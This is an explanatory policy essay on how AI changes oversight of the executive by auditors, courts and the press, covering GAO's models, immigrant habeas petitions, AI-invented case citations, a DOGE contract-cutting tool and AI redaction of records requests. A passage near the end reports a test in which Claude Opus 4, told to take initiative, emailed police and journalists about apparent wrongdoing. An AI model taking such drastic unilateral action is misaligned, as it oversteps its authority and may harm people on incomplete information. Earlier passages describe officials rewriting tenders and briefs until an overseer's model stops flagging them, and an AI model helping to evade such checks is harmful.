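For many of an auditor's tasks, a model only has to be good enough, because the work does not get harder when the ministry buys better AI. One example is matching pension payments against a list of deaths, and England's Audit Commission was already matching records in the 1990s. Others are transcribing interviews, copying figures from scanned invoices and finding every contract that mentions a particular company. An open model that does these tasks well today will still do them well next year.

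An auditor can also split up a task that is too long for its model. Suppose an agency uses a frontier model to write a 300-page cost estimate that would have taken an economist three weeks. The auditor's weaker model can look up each citation, redo each calculation and compare each assumption with the agency's earlier reports. Few of those steps would take a person more than an hour. The model might still miss a problem that is only visible in the estimate as a whole, such as two chapters that count the same saving.

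A lag matters much more when the executive is trying to defeat the check. An official who wants a friend's company to win a contract could use a frontier model to write tender terms that favour it but look ordinary. If he knows which open model the auditor uses, he can download it too and keep rewriting the terms until it stops flagging them. The auditor can reduce this disadvantage of open weights by keeping its instructions to the model secret, changing models without notice and having people read a random sample of tenders.

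Auditors also need the strongest model they can get when they look for hidden flaws in a payment system or signs that a skilled insider has altered its records. It makes sense for most offices to keep an open model for routine work and confidential files, and pay for a closed frontier model for the hardest cases. If a government or supplier withdrew the closed model, the office would lose some of its ability to investigate but could continue most of its audits.

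### Who is running models on their own machines?

GAO began putting a language model inside its own infrastructure in 2023. Ariga wanted it there "so that we control what comes in [and] what goes out". The system, Galileo, started with pre-trained models. Ariga did not name them or say whether their weights were open in his interview for FedScoop's *GAO in ‘experimentation phase’ with AI model to query reports*. In August 2025 GAO's chief information officer, Beth Killoran, said staff had been feeding Galileo all of GAO's audit reports and comparing its answers with those of human auditors. MeriTalk reported that she said they were having "pretty high success" but gave no figures.

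She also said GAO would move entirely to the cloud by the end of that year, so GAO may now control Galileo without owning the computers it runs on. Progress has been slow, and in March 2026 GAO still listed its generative AI tool for staff as a late-stage prototype. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, leaves open whether to build or buy each tool. For commercial models, GAO plans to rely partly on contract terms to protect its data. GAO rates its own work on data and infrastructure as "foundational", the lowest of three levels.

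The Library of Congress also wants its own platform. It asked for an extra $5.4 million to develop and manage models that would analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). That is a small sum beside GAO's budget of more than $800 million. Robert Newlen, the acting librarian, told a House subcommittee that without a platform the library would be left behind, "as will Congress". The request is not evidence that such a platform works.

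Executives are also using open models, sometimes to read what legislatures produce. Officials at the UK's Department for Business and Trade wanted open models to analyse large numbers of consultation responses and the sentiment of parliamentary debates. The department found that ordinary processors were too slow for the more powerful models, so it set up graphics chips. In the United States, *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) describes an open-source tool for running models on sensitive government documents. Maiya, who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, tested the tool on documents including the annual defence law passed by Congress.

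France went further with LLaMandement, the government model for parliamentary amendments that Schneier and Sanders mention. The finance ministry's tax administration built it by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama on summaries of past amendments. When members of parliament propose thousands of changes to a budget, officials must work out what each would do and brief the minister who will answer it in the chamber. LLaMandement writes neutral summaries for those officials. This helps the executive respond to parliament faster, although accurate summaries could also help legislators get better answers.

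The ministry released its trained models and the data behind them, so the opposition could run the same software on the same amendments. That would give it the summaries, but not access to the ministry's tax records or to the officials who estimate what each amendment would cost.

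## Can courts keep up with an executive that acts faster?

Judges have powers that auditors and opposition parties lack. They can order a ministry to hand over its records or stop what it is doing, and they can make its officials testify under oath. But they can act only when somebody sues, and they then decide that person's case, which may not help thousands of others in the same position.

AI can affect how well courts check the executive even if no judge uses it. It can help the government act faster and argue its side, and it can help people who can't afford a lawyer to sue. Judges may also use it to work through both sides' filings.

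### Acting before a judge can intervene

A judge can issue an emergency order within hours of a lawsuit, forbidding the government to go ahead until the court has heard the case. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI systems could coordinate and complete an unlawful action before a judge can stop it. The people harmed would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get and may be inadequate. In the United States, the federal government is immune from claims for damages unless Congress has agreed to them, and the Supreme Court has left few ways to sue federal officers personally.

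An executive can act faster than the courts even without AI. On 15 March 2025 the Trump administration was flying more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador when a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered the planes back. They landed anyway, and the men spent four months in the prison. That operation needed aircraft and guards, and lawyers had some warning of it. An AI agent could cancel 40,000 work permits in a database overnight without anyone outside the agency noticing.

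A court could order the agency to restore the permits, but it couldn't easily give back the jobs people lost in the meantime. Speed matters most when nobody can reverse the action, as when the government deports someone or publishes their medical records. The best protection in such cases is a compulsory delay. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held that about 24 hours' notice was too little for Venezuelans facing removal under the wartime law the government had used in March. Congress could require longer notice before any automated system does something irreversible to a person, with an exception for real emergencies.

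O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that a government AI system might act online without revealing whose it is. If it hacked someone's accounts, that person would not know whom to sue.

### One policy, thousands of lawsuits

Until June 2025, a single federal judge could sometimes issue a universal injunction, which barred the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA*, a case about the president's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue such injunctions. An injunction may go no further than needed to give the people suing complete relief.

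The ruling addressed a reasonable complaint that opponents of a policy could sue in several districts and needed only one sympathetic judge, while the government had to win every time. But if an unlawful policy harms 50,000 people, one successful lawsuit may now protect only the people who brought it. The others have to sue too or find someone to bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Court left class actions available but did not decide whether judges can still cancel an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

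### The detention petitions

Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026) describes the policy change that led to the largest recent test of case-by-case review. A 1996 law requires officials to detain certain immigrants who are "seeking admission" to the United States. Earlier administrations, including Trump's first, applied it to people who had recently entered the country. In July 2025 the administration extended it to almost everyone without legal status, so people who had lived in the country for decades could no longer ask for release on bond. Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian, had arrived in 2005 and received a work permit before officers detained him in 2025.

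He petitioned for habeas corpus, an old procedure in which the government must justify to a judge why it is holding someone. Tens of thousands of others did the same. *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counts 83,328 cases between January 2025 and 29 September 2026, including some duplicates. Filings peaked in February 2026 and began to slow in April.

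Lawyers tried to settle the question for everyone at once. A federal court in California certified a class action and ordered bond hearings, according to Nepyork's *31,357 Immigrants File Habeas Petitions to Challenge ICE Detention Over Six Months*. In March 2026 an appeals court suspended most of the order's effect outside the California court's district while it considered the government's appeal, so detainees elsewhere had to keep filing individually.

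By 1 April 2026, 410 judges had sided with the detainees and rejected the government's reading of the law, while 41 had accepted it, according to a Politico count cited by Law360. But a district judge's ruling binds the government only in that case, so officials who lost could still detain other people on the same reasoning. Nine appeals courts have since rejected the policy and two have accepted it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear da Cunha's case on 1 October, when the policy was almost 15 months old.

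How long detained immigrants waited for a decision depended heavily on the court. *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026) found that judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more, while those in Minnesota often took less than two weeks. Some detainees asked to be deported rather than wait. The number of cases doesn't explain the difference, because California courts usually closed theirs within weeks despite having 15,735 petitions to Mississippi's 871. Software that helped judges read petitions faster might therefore have done little to shorten the longest delays.

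The government also had some control over which judges it faced. Detainees normally have to petition in the district where they are held, and the government chooses where to hold them. One of the two appeals courts that accepted the policy covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which together account for a quarter of the petitions.

Even a detainee who won in court might not go free. Michigan Public (2026) reviewed about 500 successful petitions and found that many orders in Michigan gave the government a few business days to release the person or hold a bond hearing, and then to report what had happened. In New Jersey, the Justice Department admitted to 56 violations of court orders in 547 immigration cases, according to Above the Law's *DOJ Tries Acting Normal In New Jersey* (2026). Officials had moved detainees out of the state, failed to hold bond hearings on time and filed documents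 late.

Courts have their own version of coverage, since the share of people they protect depends on how many sue, how many of those win and how often the government obeys. Law360 reports one lawyer's estimate that fewer than 20% of detainees sue. The government lost 35 of 40 cases that The Washington Times (2026) sampled, or about 88%. If officials obeyed 90% of the orders, courts would protect roughly 16% of detainees:

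0.20 × 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.16

The result is only a rough guide, because the inputs come from different places and months and people with strong cases may be more likely to sue. But it suggests most of the loss happens before a judge is involved. If detainees won every case and officials obeyed every order, the figure would rise only to 20%. If every detainee sued, it would rise to 79%, but the courts would have five times as many petitions to decide.

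### How much of the surge was AI?

AI probably contributed very little to the flood of immigrant habeas cases. *Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift* (Karp, 2026) attributes the flood to a new detention policy, which rested on a new reading of an old statute and needed no software.

Ordinary templates gave detainees much of the help a chatbot might have given. The Washington Times reported that a lawyers' association published model petitions in August 2025. In Arizona, according to Phoenix New Times, a legal aid group gave detainees templates, paid the $5 filing fee and delivered the papers to the court. The templates worked because nearly all the detainees had the same legal argument. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ICE Detainees Successfully ‘Swarm’ Courts Seeking Due Process* compared the petitions to a swarm of drones, all acting separately against one target.

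The lawyers Karp interviewed thought the government's attorneys were struggling most to keep up. The Justice Department had lost about a quarter of its attorneys in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Under Trump, DOJ Makes Errors in Court, Testing Judges’ Patience*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Immigration Agenda Upends West Texas US Attorney’s Office* reports that in San Antonio the department borrowed lawyers from other agencies, and a lawyer for immigrants complained that its replies often ignored the facts and repeated stock arguments. Good drafting software would have helped the government more than the detainees in this situation.

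A template may be of little use in the next mass dispute. If an agency wrongly refused 80,000 benefit claims, each for different factual reasons, claimants would need a person or an AI system to read each file.

### Lawsuits written with a chatbot

The evidence that AI is bringing people to court is stronger outside immigration detention. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding petitions from prisoners and detainees. People without lawyers accounted for 16.8% of cases in the 2025 financial year, compared with about 11% over two decades. An AI detector found machine-written text in 1% of a sample of complaints from 2023 and in 18% of those from early 2026. It had flagged only one of about 800 complaints filed before chatbots were available.

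The increase is in fields such as consumer credit, foreclosure and civil rights, where the main task is to tell a story in the right format. There is almost no increase in patent and securities cases. Self-represented cases also create more work than they used to. By the second quarter of 2025, the filings and orders they generated per court in their first 180 days were 158% above the pre-AI average. Courts can't hire more judges to handle this work, because only Congress can create the posts.

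Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise. Complaints whose style suggested AI use cited more law than the others but won no more often, and 61.1% of them ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6% of the others. This may be because AI encouraged people with weak cases to file when they would otherwise have given up, and not because it made anyone's complaint worse.

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that federal agencies have been enforcing the law less, which leaves more people to sue for themselves. It also objects that Shah and Levy rely on a proprietary detector with little published testing.

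Cohen-Sasson's breakdown of cases by subject gives little sign that chatbots have yet produced a wave of lawsuits against federal departments. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases, but many of those concern local police or employers. The share fell in Social Security and immigration cases, where the defendant is usually the federal government, though a falling share can also mean that more people found lawyers.

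### Cases that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, which lawyers sometimes cite in filings. In a Michigan detention case, the government cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a 2018 appeals court ruling, to argue that the court couldn't second-guess a decision about bond. Judge Hala Jarbou looked up the cited page and found a dispute about commercial arbitration. In her order, which Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026) reproduces, she concluded that AI probably produced the citation. She warned the government but did not penalise it.

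A government lawyer in North Carolina resigned over a brief with fabricated quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error*. The plaintiff, a retired Air Force colonel and attorney representing himself against the Defense Department, spotted the fabrications, which few people suing without a lawyer could have done.

Private lawyers make the same mistake, and it can damage a good case against a public body. In England, a barrister suing a London council over a homeless client's housing cited five cases that did not exist. In June 2025 the High Court concluded that she had either used AI or deliberately put in false citations, and referred her to her regulator.

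Courts can use software to catch citations to cases that don't exist. It takes more work to catch a brief that misdescribes a real decision, because somebody has to read the decision.

### What judges do with AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of the respondents had used an AI tool in their work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), but only about 22% used one weekly or daily. These figures may be too high, because judges interested in AI had more reason to reply.

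LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that legal research was federal judges' most common use of AI, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8%, or about two judges, used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents that they file in cases, according to Practice Source's *Lawsites Report*. Others use it for preparation. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that a Florida magistrate judge told a conference he had researched a question with an AI tool during a hearing.

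Judges' offices have made serious errors too. In October 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI in preparing faulty orders, which the judges had withdrawn. An opposing party may notice an invented case in a brief before the judge relies on it, but an order that cites one has already taken effect by the time the parties read it.

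### Should courts have their own models?

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test frontier models. Judges could use it to check citations, or to compare an agency's explanation with the 10,000 pages of evidence behind it. Judicial control matters because the courts got cheap access to Claude through an executive agency, which cancelled it during a dispute that had nothing to do with the courts.

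It would also make it easier for a judge to consult a model privately, and the parties might never find out. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article about AI and contracts, likens this to commissioning an expert report that nobody can cross-examine. The answers can also depend on who is asking. In one criminal case the article cites, judges on opposite sides of the decision used competing ChatGPT queries about whether everyone knows a hot car is dangerous.

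US courts already have a procedure for outside experts that would also suit AI. A judge who appoints an expert must let both sides see the findings and question the expert. A judge who relies on a model could similarly give the parties the question, the name of the model and the full answer, and invite them to respond. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling in which a judge had openly used ChatGPT. It let the ruling stand because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot, but warned that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning.

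Some threats to judicial independence would remain even with disclosure. The government appears in thousands of cases a year. If its lawyers knew which model judges used, they could rewrite each brief until that model rated it persuasive, and learn from every result, which someone suing once can't do. Judges' use of AI could also weaken public confidence, and courts depend on people accepting their decisions. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which people had more trust in judges who relied on their own expertise than in judges who used AI.

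Clear rules would help with both problems, but the US federal judiciary's attempt to write rules for AI has stalled and officials may shelve it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has at least published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes how judges use AI and what safeguards apply.

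### Government software that obeys court orders

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the executive's AI could comply automatically with court orders as well as subpoenas. This could be useful in cases like the New Jersey violations. When a judge forbids the government to move a detainee, the court could send a digitally signed instruction to the detention agency's system, which would then block any transfer. The system could also book the bond hearing and send the court a report when the deadline passed.

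This would prevent careless violations better than deliberate ones. An official could still put the detainee on a bus without entering the transfer, and whoever runs the system could switch the feature off. A useful version would therefore notify the court whenever someone overrode an instruction. Judges would learn of a violation within minutes, perhaps before the bus crossed the state line.

Many court orders are too vague for software to carry out. A system can block a detainee's transfer, but it can't reliably decide whether a hearing was fair or an agency has reconsidered a rule in good faith. As with subpoenas, the government also needs a chance to object, so automatic compliance is easiest to justify when the order keeps things as they are. If a transfer is blocked, for example, the government can still move the detainee if it wins an appeal.

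### Should judges defer less?

Judges have traditionally deferred to agencies partly because agencies know more. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what an unclear statute means, but judges still defer heavily on technical questions, such as how many deaths a pollution limit would prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether that deference is still justified if AI can give a court comparable expertise.

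Caputo thinks AI could let judges test an agency's evidence and assumptions as well as its procedure. He treats this as more speculative than his plan for judges to defer to agencies that audit their AI. The Supreme Court isn't moving consistently toward closer review, since in 2025 it told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews.

Judges could start with errors that software can detect reliably, such as a benefit that the agency counted twice, and ask the agency's lawyers to explain them. Letting a judge rerun the agency's forecast with different assumptions is riskier, because several assumptions may be defensible and the more than 600 US district judges could reach conflicting results on the same rule.

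Weaker deference would also help anyone who sues, including companies trying to overturn a sound safety rule. A chemical manufacturer can afford to have AI search every page of the record for a weak assumption, and it will usually have better lawyers than the people the rule protects.

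## What does the press gain, and what does it lose?

Unlike courts, news organisations can't make officials testify or hand over files, and most get no money from the state. Private funding keeps the government from controlling their budgets but leaves them dependent on readers, advertisers and donors. They learn about the executive mainly from data it publishes, public-records requests and leaks.

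AI makes it much easier for reporters to read whatever they obtain. But they may obtain less if AI takes over the work of officials who might have talked to them, or if agencies use AI to black out more of what they release.

### The contracts marked "munchable"

In 2025 a source gave ProPublica internal documents from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including an SD card containing the code of an AI tool. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, had written the first version on his second day on the job. The tool prompted a language model to assess, from roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, how closely the work was connected to patient care. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could supposedly do without them.

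The reporters read the prompts, compared the model's answers with the contracts and checked public contracting websites to see which ones the department had cancelled. They also showed the code to half a dozen AI and procurement experts, who all found it flawed. The model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It had also classified equipment for lifting immobile patients as several steps removed from their care.

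ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said people had reviewed every cancellation.

Democrats in Congress had been asking the department, without success, what it had cancelled. After the story appeared, two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported. The press had obtained information that legislators could not. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* credits the source, close reading of the code and interviews, so AI doesn't explain how the press got it.

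Automation helped the reporters in one respect. If dozens of officials had each picked some contracts to cut, the reporters would have needed dozens of interviews to explain the choices. Instead, a few pages of prompts contained the criteria for all 2,000 contracts, and one person could leak them. Civio, by contrast, spent seven years trying to get the code of Spain's electricity discount program through official channels.

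### A million votes in California

California's 120 state legislators consider about 5,000 bills in each two-year session, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *My Legislator*. Few newsrooms can follow them all. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, built a database called Digital Democracy that collects hearing transcripts, votes, bills and political donations. AI searches it for unusual patterns and sends reporters "tip sheets". A reporter then has to find out whether a pattern means anything.

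One pattern was that legislators rarely vote against bills they want to stop. CalMatters told the Online Journalism Awards that Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time in a million votes. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* describes how grieving parents campaigned for bills aimed at fentanyl dealers, and how those bills died in committee without a recorded "no". Someone watching one hearing would have noticed a few members not voting, but couldn't have known how common this was.

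The National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026) gives another example, a committee that stopped a bill on wildfire liability. The database showed that members of the committee had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill. This doesn't prove that the money changed any votes, because unions also give to legislators who already agree with them.

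Digital Democracy is a form of police-patrol oversight, but of the legislature rather than the executive. This works because votes, hearings and donations are public and come in a regular format. Reporters could examine a ministry's contracts or safety inspections in the same way if the ministry published them, but not decisions it doesn't disclose. The database could still help check the executive indirectly, by letting voters see when their legislators avoid a difficult question.

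### Three million pages at once

On 30 January 2026, the US Justice Department released more than 3 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images from its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender with many powerful friends. Congress had passed a law requiring the release. A government could once have relied on that volume to hide anything embarrassing. At a minute per page, one person would need 50,000 hours to read the pages, or about 25 years of full-time work. A machine that processes 1,000 tokens a second, like the one in the earlier example of a committee's minority staff, could read them in 24 days, and a hundred such machines could do it in about six hours.

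The Reuters Institute interviewed editors about how they searched the files. The department's search page was so poor that the BBC copied the documents into its own database. The New York Times built tools that search by meaning as well as by exact words and extract text from images, audio and video. Its reporters treated the results as tips. They might need to check an email about a meeting against flight logs, for example, before writing about it. George Zornick of the Guardian warned that AI can overstate a person's connection to Epstein, which could put a newspaper in legal trouble.

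Searching is also easier when reporters know what they are looking for. The Times team started with about 30 names and a set of questions from years of earlier reporting. Kirsten Danis, its senior investigations editor, said the real challenge was "finding the unknowns".

A BBC listener searching the files for initials, shortened names and places found an email suggesting that the former Prince Andrew had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. She told the BBC, which reported it, and police arrested the former prince in February on suspicion of misconduct in public office. This was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and it worked because the files were open to anyone patient enough to search them.

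Bad formatting is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. In 2025, a House committee published 33,295 pages of Epstein records, mostly as image files in a disorganised online folder. One Reddit user used AI to make more than 8,100 of the files searchable, according to beSpacific's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*.

Releasing documents in bulk therefore hides much less than it used to, but withholding them hides as much as ever. The Justice Department described the January release as the final batch, although it was still withholding millions of files. Columbia Journalism Review's *In the DOJ’s Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026) suggests that the department may have wanted confusion. That is hard to establish from the failures alone. Michigan Public reported that NPR reporters found victims' names and photographs unredacted,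 which haste could explain as easily as an intent to confuse.

A government can also still gain time by releasing a large volume of documents, because people have to verify each story. AI-generated fakes and misread emails circulated alongside the real documents. Guardian reporters had to trace screenshots from social media back to the originals before they could say what the files contained.

### Fewer people who could leak

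Some of the worst abuses by the US government became public only because an official or soldier talked. O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers, the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. They expect developers to build government AI to keep secrets, and worry that officials will therefore give it their most controversial work.

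A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one talks is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows about a secret operation has an independent 1% chance of leaking it to the press, the chance of at least one leak is about 87% when 200 people know. If AI agents do most of the work and only 10 people know, it falls to just under 10%. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but replacing most of the people involved with AI agents would make the operation much easier to keep secret.

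The Veterans Affairs leak suggests a partial offset. The few people who remain may include engineers with access to the prompts, code and logs, so each leak could reveal more. But an agency investigating a leak would have fewer suspects, which might discourage the remaining staff from talking.

Government AI that alerts Congress to abuses, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, might replace some of the lost leaks. But an AI agent may misunderstand what it sees. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when testers gave its Claude Opus 4 model access to a computer and told it to take initiative, the model often responded to apparent wrongdoing with drastic steps such as emailing the police and journalists. The company warned that such steps could be mistaken if the model had incomplete or misleading information. For example, a model that saw only part of the file on an undercover police operation might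 take it for a crime.

Someone could also plant false evidence to make the system accuse a rival, or to trick it into sending secrets outside the agency. Restricting reports to inspectors general and congressional committees with security clearances would reduce that danger. But the press would then get nothing directly, and if a committee ignored a report, the system couldn't take it to a newspaper as a human whistleblower can.

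They also suggest using AI to protect human whistleblowers by giving them an anonymous and untraceable way to contact inspectors general, Congress and other watchdogs. This leaves the decision to a person who knows the context and avoids giving a machine permission to disclose secrets. It doesn't help if nobody is left who knows about the abuse. Anonymity also makes a false accusation harder to check, and by the time the whistleblower uses the tool, the agency's computers may already have recorded who opened the file.

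### Records requests by the thousand

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency is supposed to respond within 20 working days and can withhold some material, for instance to protect national security or personal privacy. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who represents journalists, reports in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 financial year, up by a million from a decade earlier. Many reporters no longer use the law for projects with shorter deadlines than a book.

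Chatbots have made records requests easier to write. David Cuillier, a University of Florida researcher, concluded that AI had wholly or partly written at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, also describes companies that request records in bulk and sell what they learn to businesses looking for government customers. One, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 requests a day. That would be about 3.6 million a year, more than twice the federal total, though such companies also write to states and towns. The clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, now hears from them at least once a month.

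AI is only part of the reason reporters wait so long. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 current and recent federal records staff, conducted from January to March 2026. In the survey, 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, and half did not know whether they had. Of those who had, 58% thought such requests made up no more than a tenth of the total. Cuillier's July figure suggests the share may have grown since.

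Agencies also have fewer staff to answer requests. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that 25 large agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff in a year while their backlogs grew by 27%. Even with no extra requests, each remaining employee would have had about 19% more to do. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff and took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. One survey respondent said their agency had received no requests since February 2025 because it had laid off the team that took them in.

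Britain has seen a similar rise in requests. Government departments and agencies received 94,526 in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). The UK's information regulator, the ICO, thinks AI may explain the increase. It tells public bodies in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a request is not invalid merely because someone wrote it with AI. A rambling request can still delay the answer, because the 20-working-day limit starts again when an authority has to ask what the requester meant, according to mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026).

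Governments can also use AI requests as an excuse to restrict access to information. In September 2025 an Australian minister blamed "AI-bot generated requests" while defending a bill to ban anonymous freedom-of-information requests and let departments refuse any request that would take more than 40 hours. The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack* reports that departments could not give a Senate inquiry evidence for this claim and admitted they didn't collect the data. The government withdrew the bill in March 2026 because the Senate did not support it, according to The Daily Aus' *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests*.

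Some US states have passed limits of their own. California declared that AI systems are not members of the public, and Indiana let agencies refuse requests they suspect are for data scraping. Indiana's rule is more worrying for journalists, because a reporter who asks for ten years of inspection records looks a lot like a data company. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, has argued that agencies should publish commonly requested information before anyone asks. That would shorten the queue without requiring officials to guess which requests deserve an answer.

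Reporters can't obtain records that agencies never created. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies protect their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of how they used AI. The Transportation Department's plan for Gemini became public through leaked meeting notes, and its seven-day limit on keeping prompts could mean that little remains by the time a reporter requests them.

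### Who decides what to black out?

Government Executive reported that almost 20% of the agencies that answered a National Archives survey were using AI or machine learning to process requests. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing a system that searches for records, removes duplicates and suggests passages to black out before release.

In one test, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page. Staff checked some of the pages by hand and found no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers that it had missed. A reporter would care more about the opposite error, redacting something the public is entitled to see. HHS puts the system's error rate below 5%, but it is unclear how the agency counts mistakes. If 5% of those redactions were unjustified, the system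 would have wrongly hidden about 7,400 passages.

HHS says human analysts review and approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, reviewing all 148,813 would take more than 200 hours, so the review could take far longer than the processing. Analysts can presumably approve all instances of a repeated name at once, but they will still be tempted to accept whatever the software proposes.

The agency also has an incentive to favour secrecy. An exposed name can cause a scandal, as the Epstein release did, while an unnecessary redaction usually has no consequences for the agency unless the requester appeals or sues. Officials who can adjust the software therefore have a reason to make it hide more. Cuillier called it "a very powerful tool for secrecy" in a Washington Post investigation summarised in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). The investigation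 found that the border agency, the Interior Department and the Justice Department were also using or acquiring AI tools for redaction, though employees still review what the tools recommend.

The same software, used well, could get records to reporters months earlier. Marshall sees little danger in using it to acknowledge requests or sort documents. He wants agencies to assess the risks more carefully before using AI for the decisions at the core of the law, and to test whether it speeds up disclosure. A newspaper could run its own test by requesting documents it already has in full from a leak, then comparing the two versions.

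### What reaches a small newsroom

Many newsrooms had already shrunk before AI arrived. The Pew Research Center estimated that US newsrooms employed about 114,000 people in 2008 and 85,000 in 2020. Software can replace some of the hours those people spent reading documents and sitting through meetings, but it can't build the trust a nervous official needs before sharing a secret.

Small newsrooms benefit most when somebody else has already collected the data. Digital Democracy can alert a local California paper whenever its legislators speak or vote on an issue, according to Editor & Publisher. The paper doesn't have to build the system, but someone has to pay for it. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists a $9 million grant in April 2026 from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Lever for Change, a non-profit that helps donors choose projects.

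Small newsrooms can also use Google's Pinpoint, which makes large collections of documents searchable. The Miami Herald used it on the Epstein files. But Lee, in *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself*, advises against using it for private data because Google gets a copy. Reporters with leaked files would be safer running an open-weight model on their own computers. They might have a particular reason to avoid Google if the leak came from the US border agency, which is acquiring a Google tool to redact its records.

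The New York Times has engineers to build its own software. The paper told the Online Journalism Awards that one of its tools, Cheatsheet, has supported dozens of investigations. A small paper can now search a public release of documents almost as easily, but it may have no lawyer to sue for the pages the government withheld and nobody free to spend a month verifying an email.

AI writes every word of the free newsletters that Civic Sunlight sends about council meetings in some twenty towns in Maine and nearby states, Columbia Journalism Review reports. Each item links to the relevant moment in the meeting video so readers can check it. This is valuable in a town with no reporter, but a mistake there could easily go unnoticed, and the newsletter covers only what officials say in public.

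Automated writing also helps people who want their sites to look like local newspapers. Metric Media, a right-wing network, runs more than a thousand sites full of automatically generated articles and has filed thousands of records requests, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Real newspapers compete with such sites for records and readers.

The press also competes with the government for public attention. Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that HHS launched what it calls a "radical transparency" website in November 2026. Publishing more records is welcome, and reporters can search them with AI. But a department that can release thousands of pages in a day can also choose which ones to release on the morning a damaging story appears. Rozenshtein's forecast of personalised government propaganda is more extreme and still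 hypothetical. Either tactic could weaken the press without censorship, because stories are unlikely to have consequences if few people notice them.
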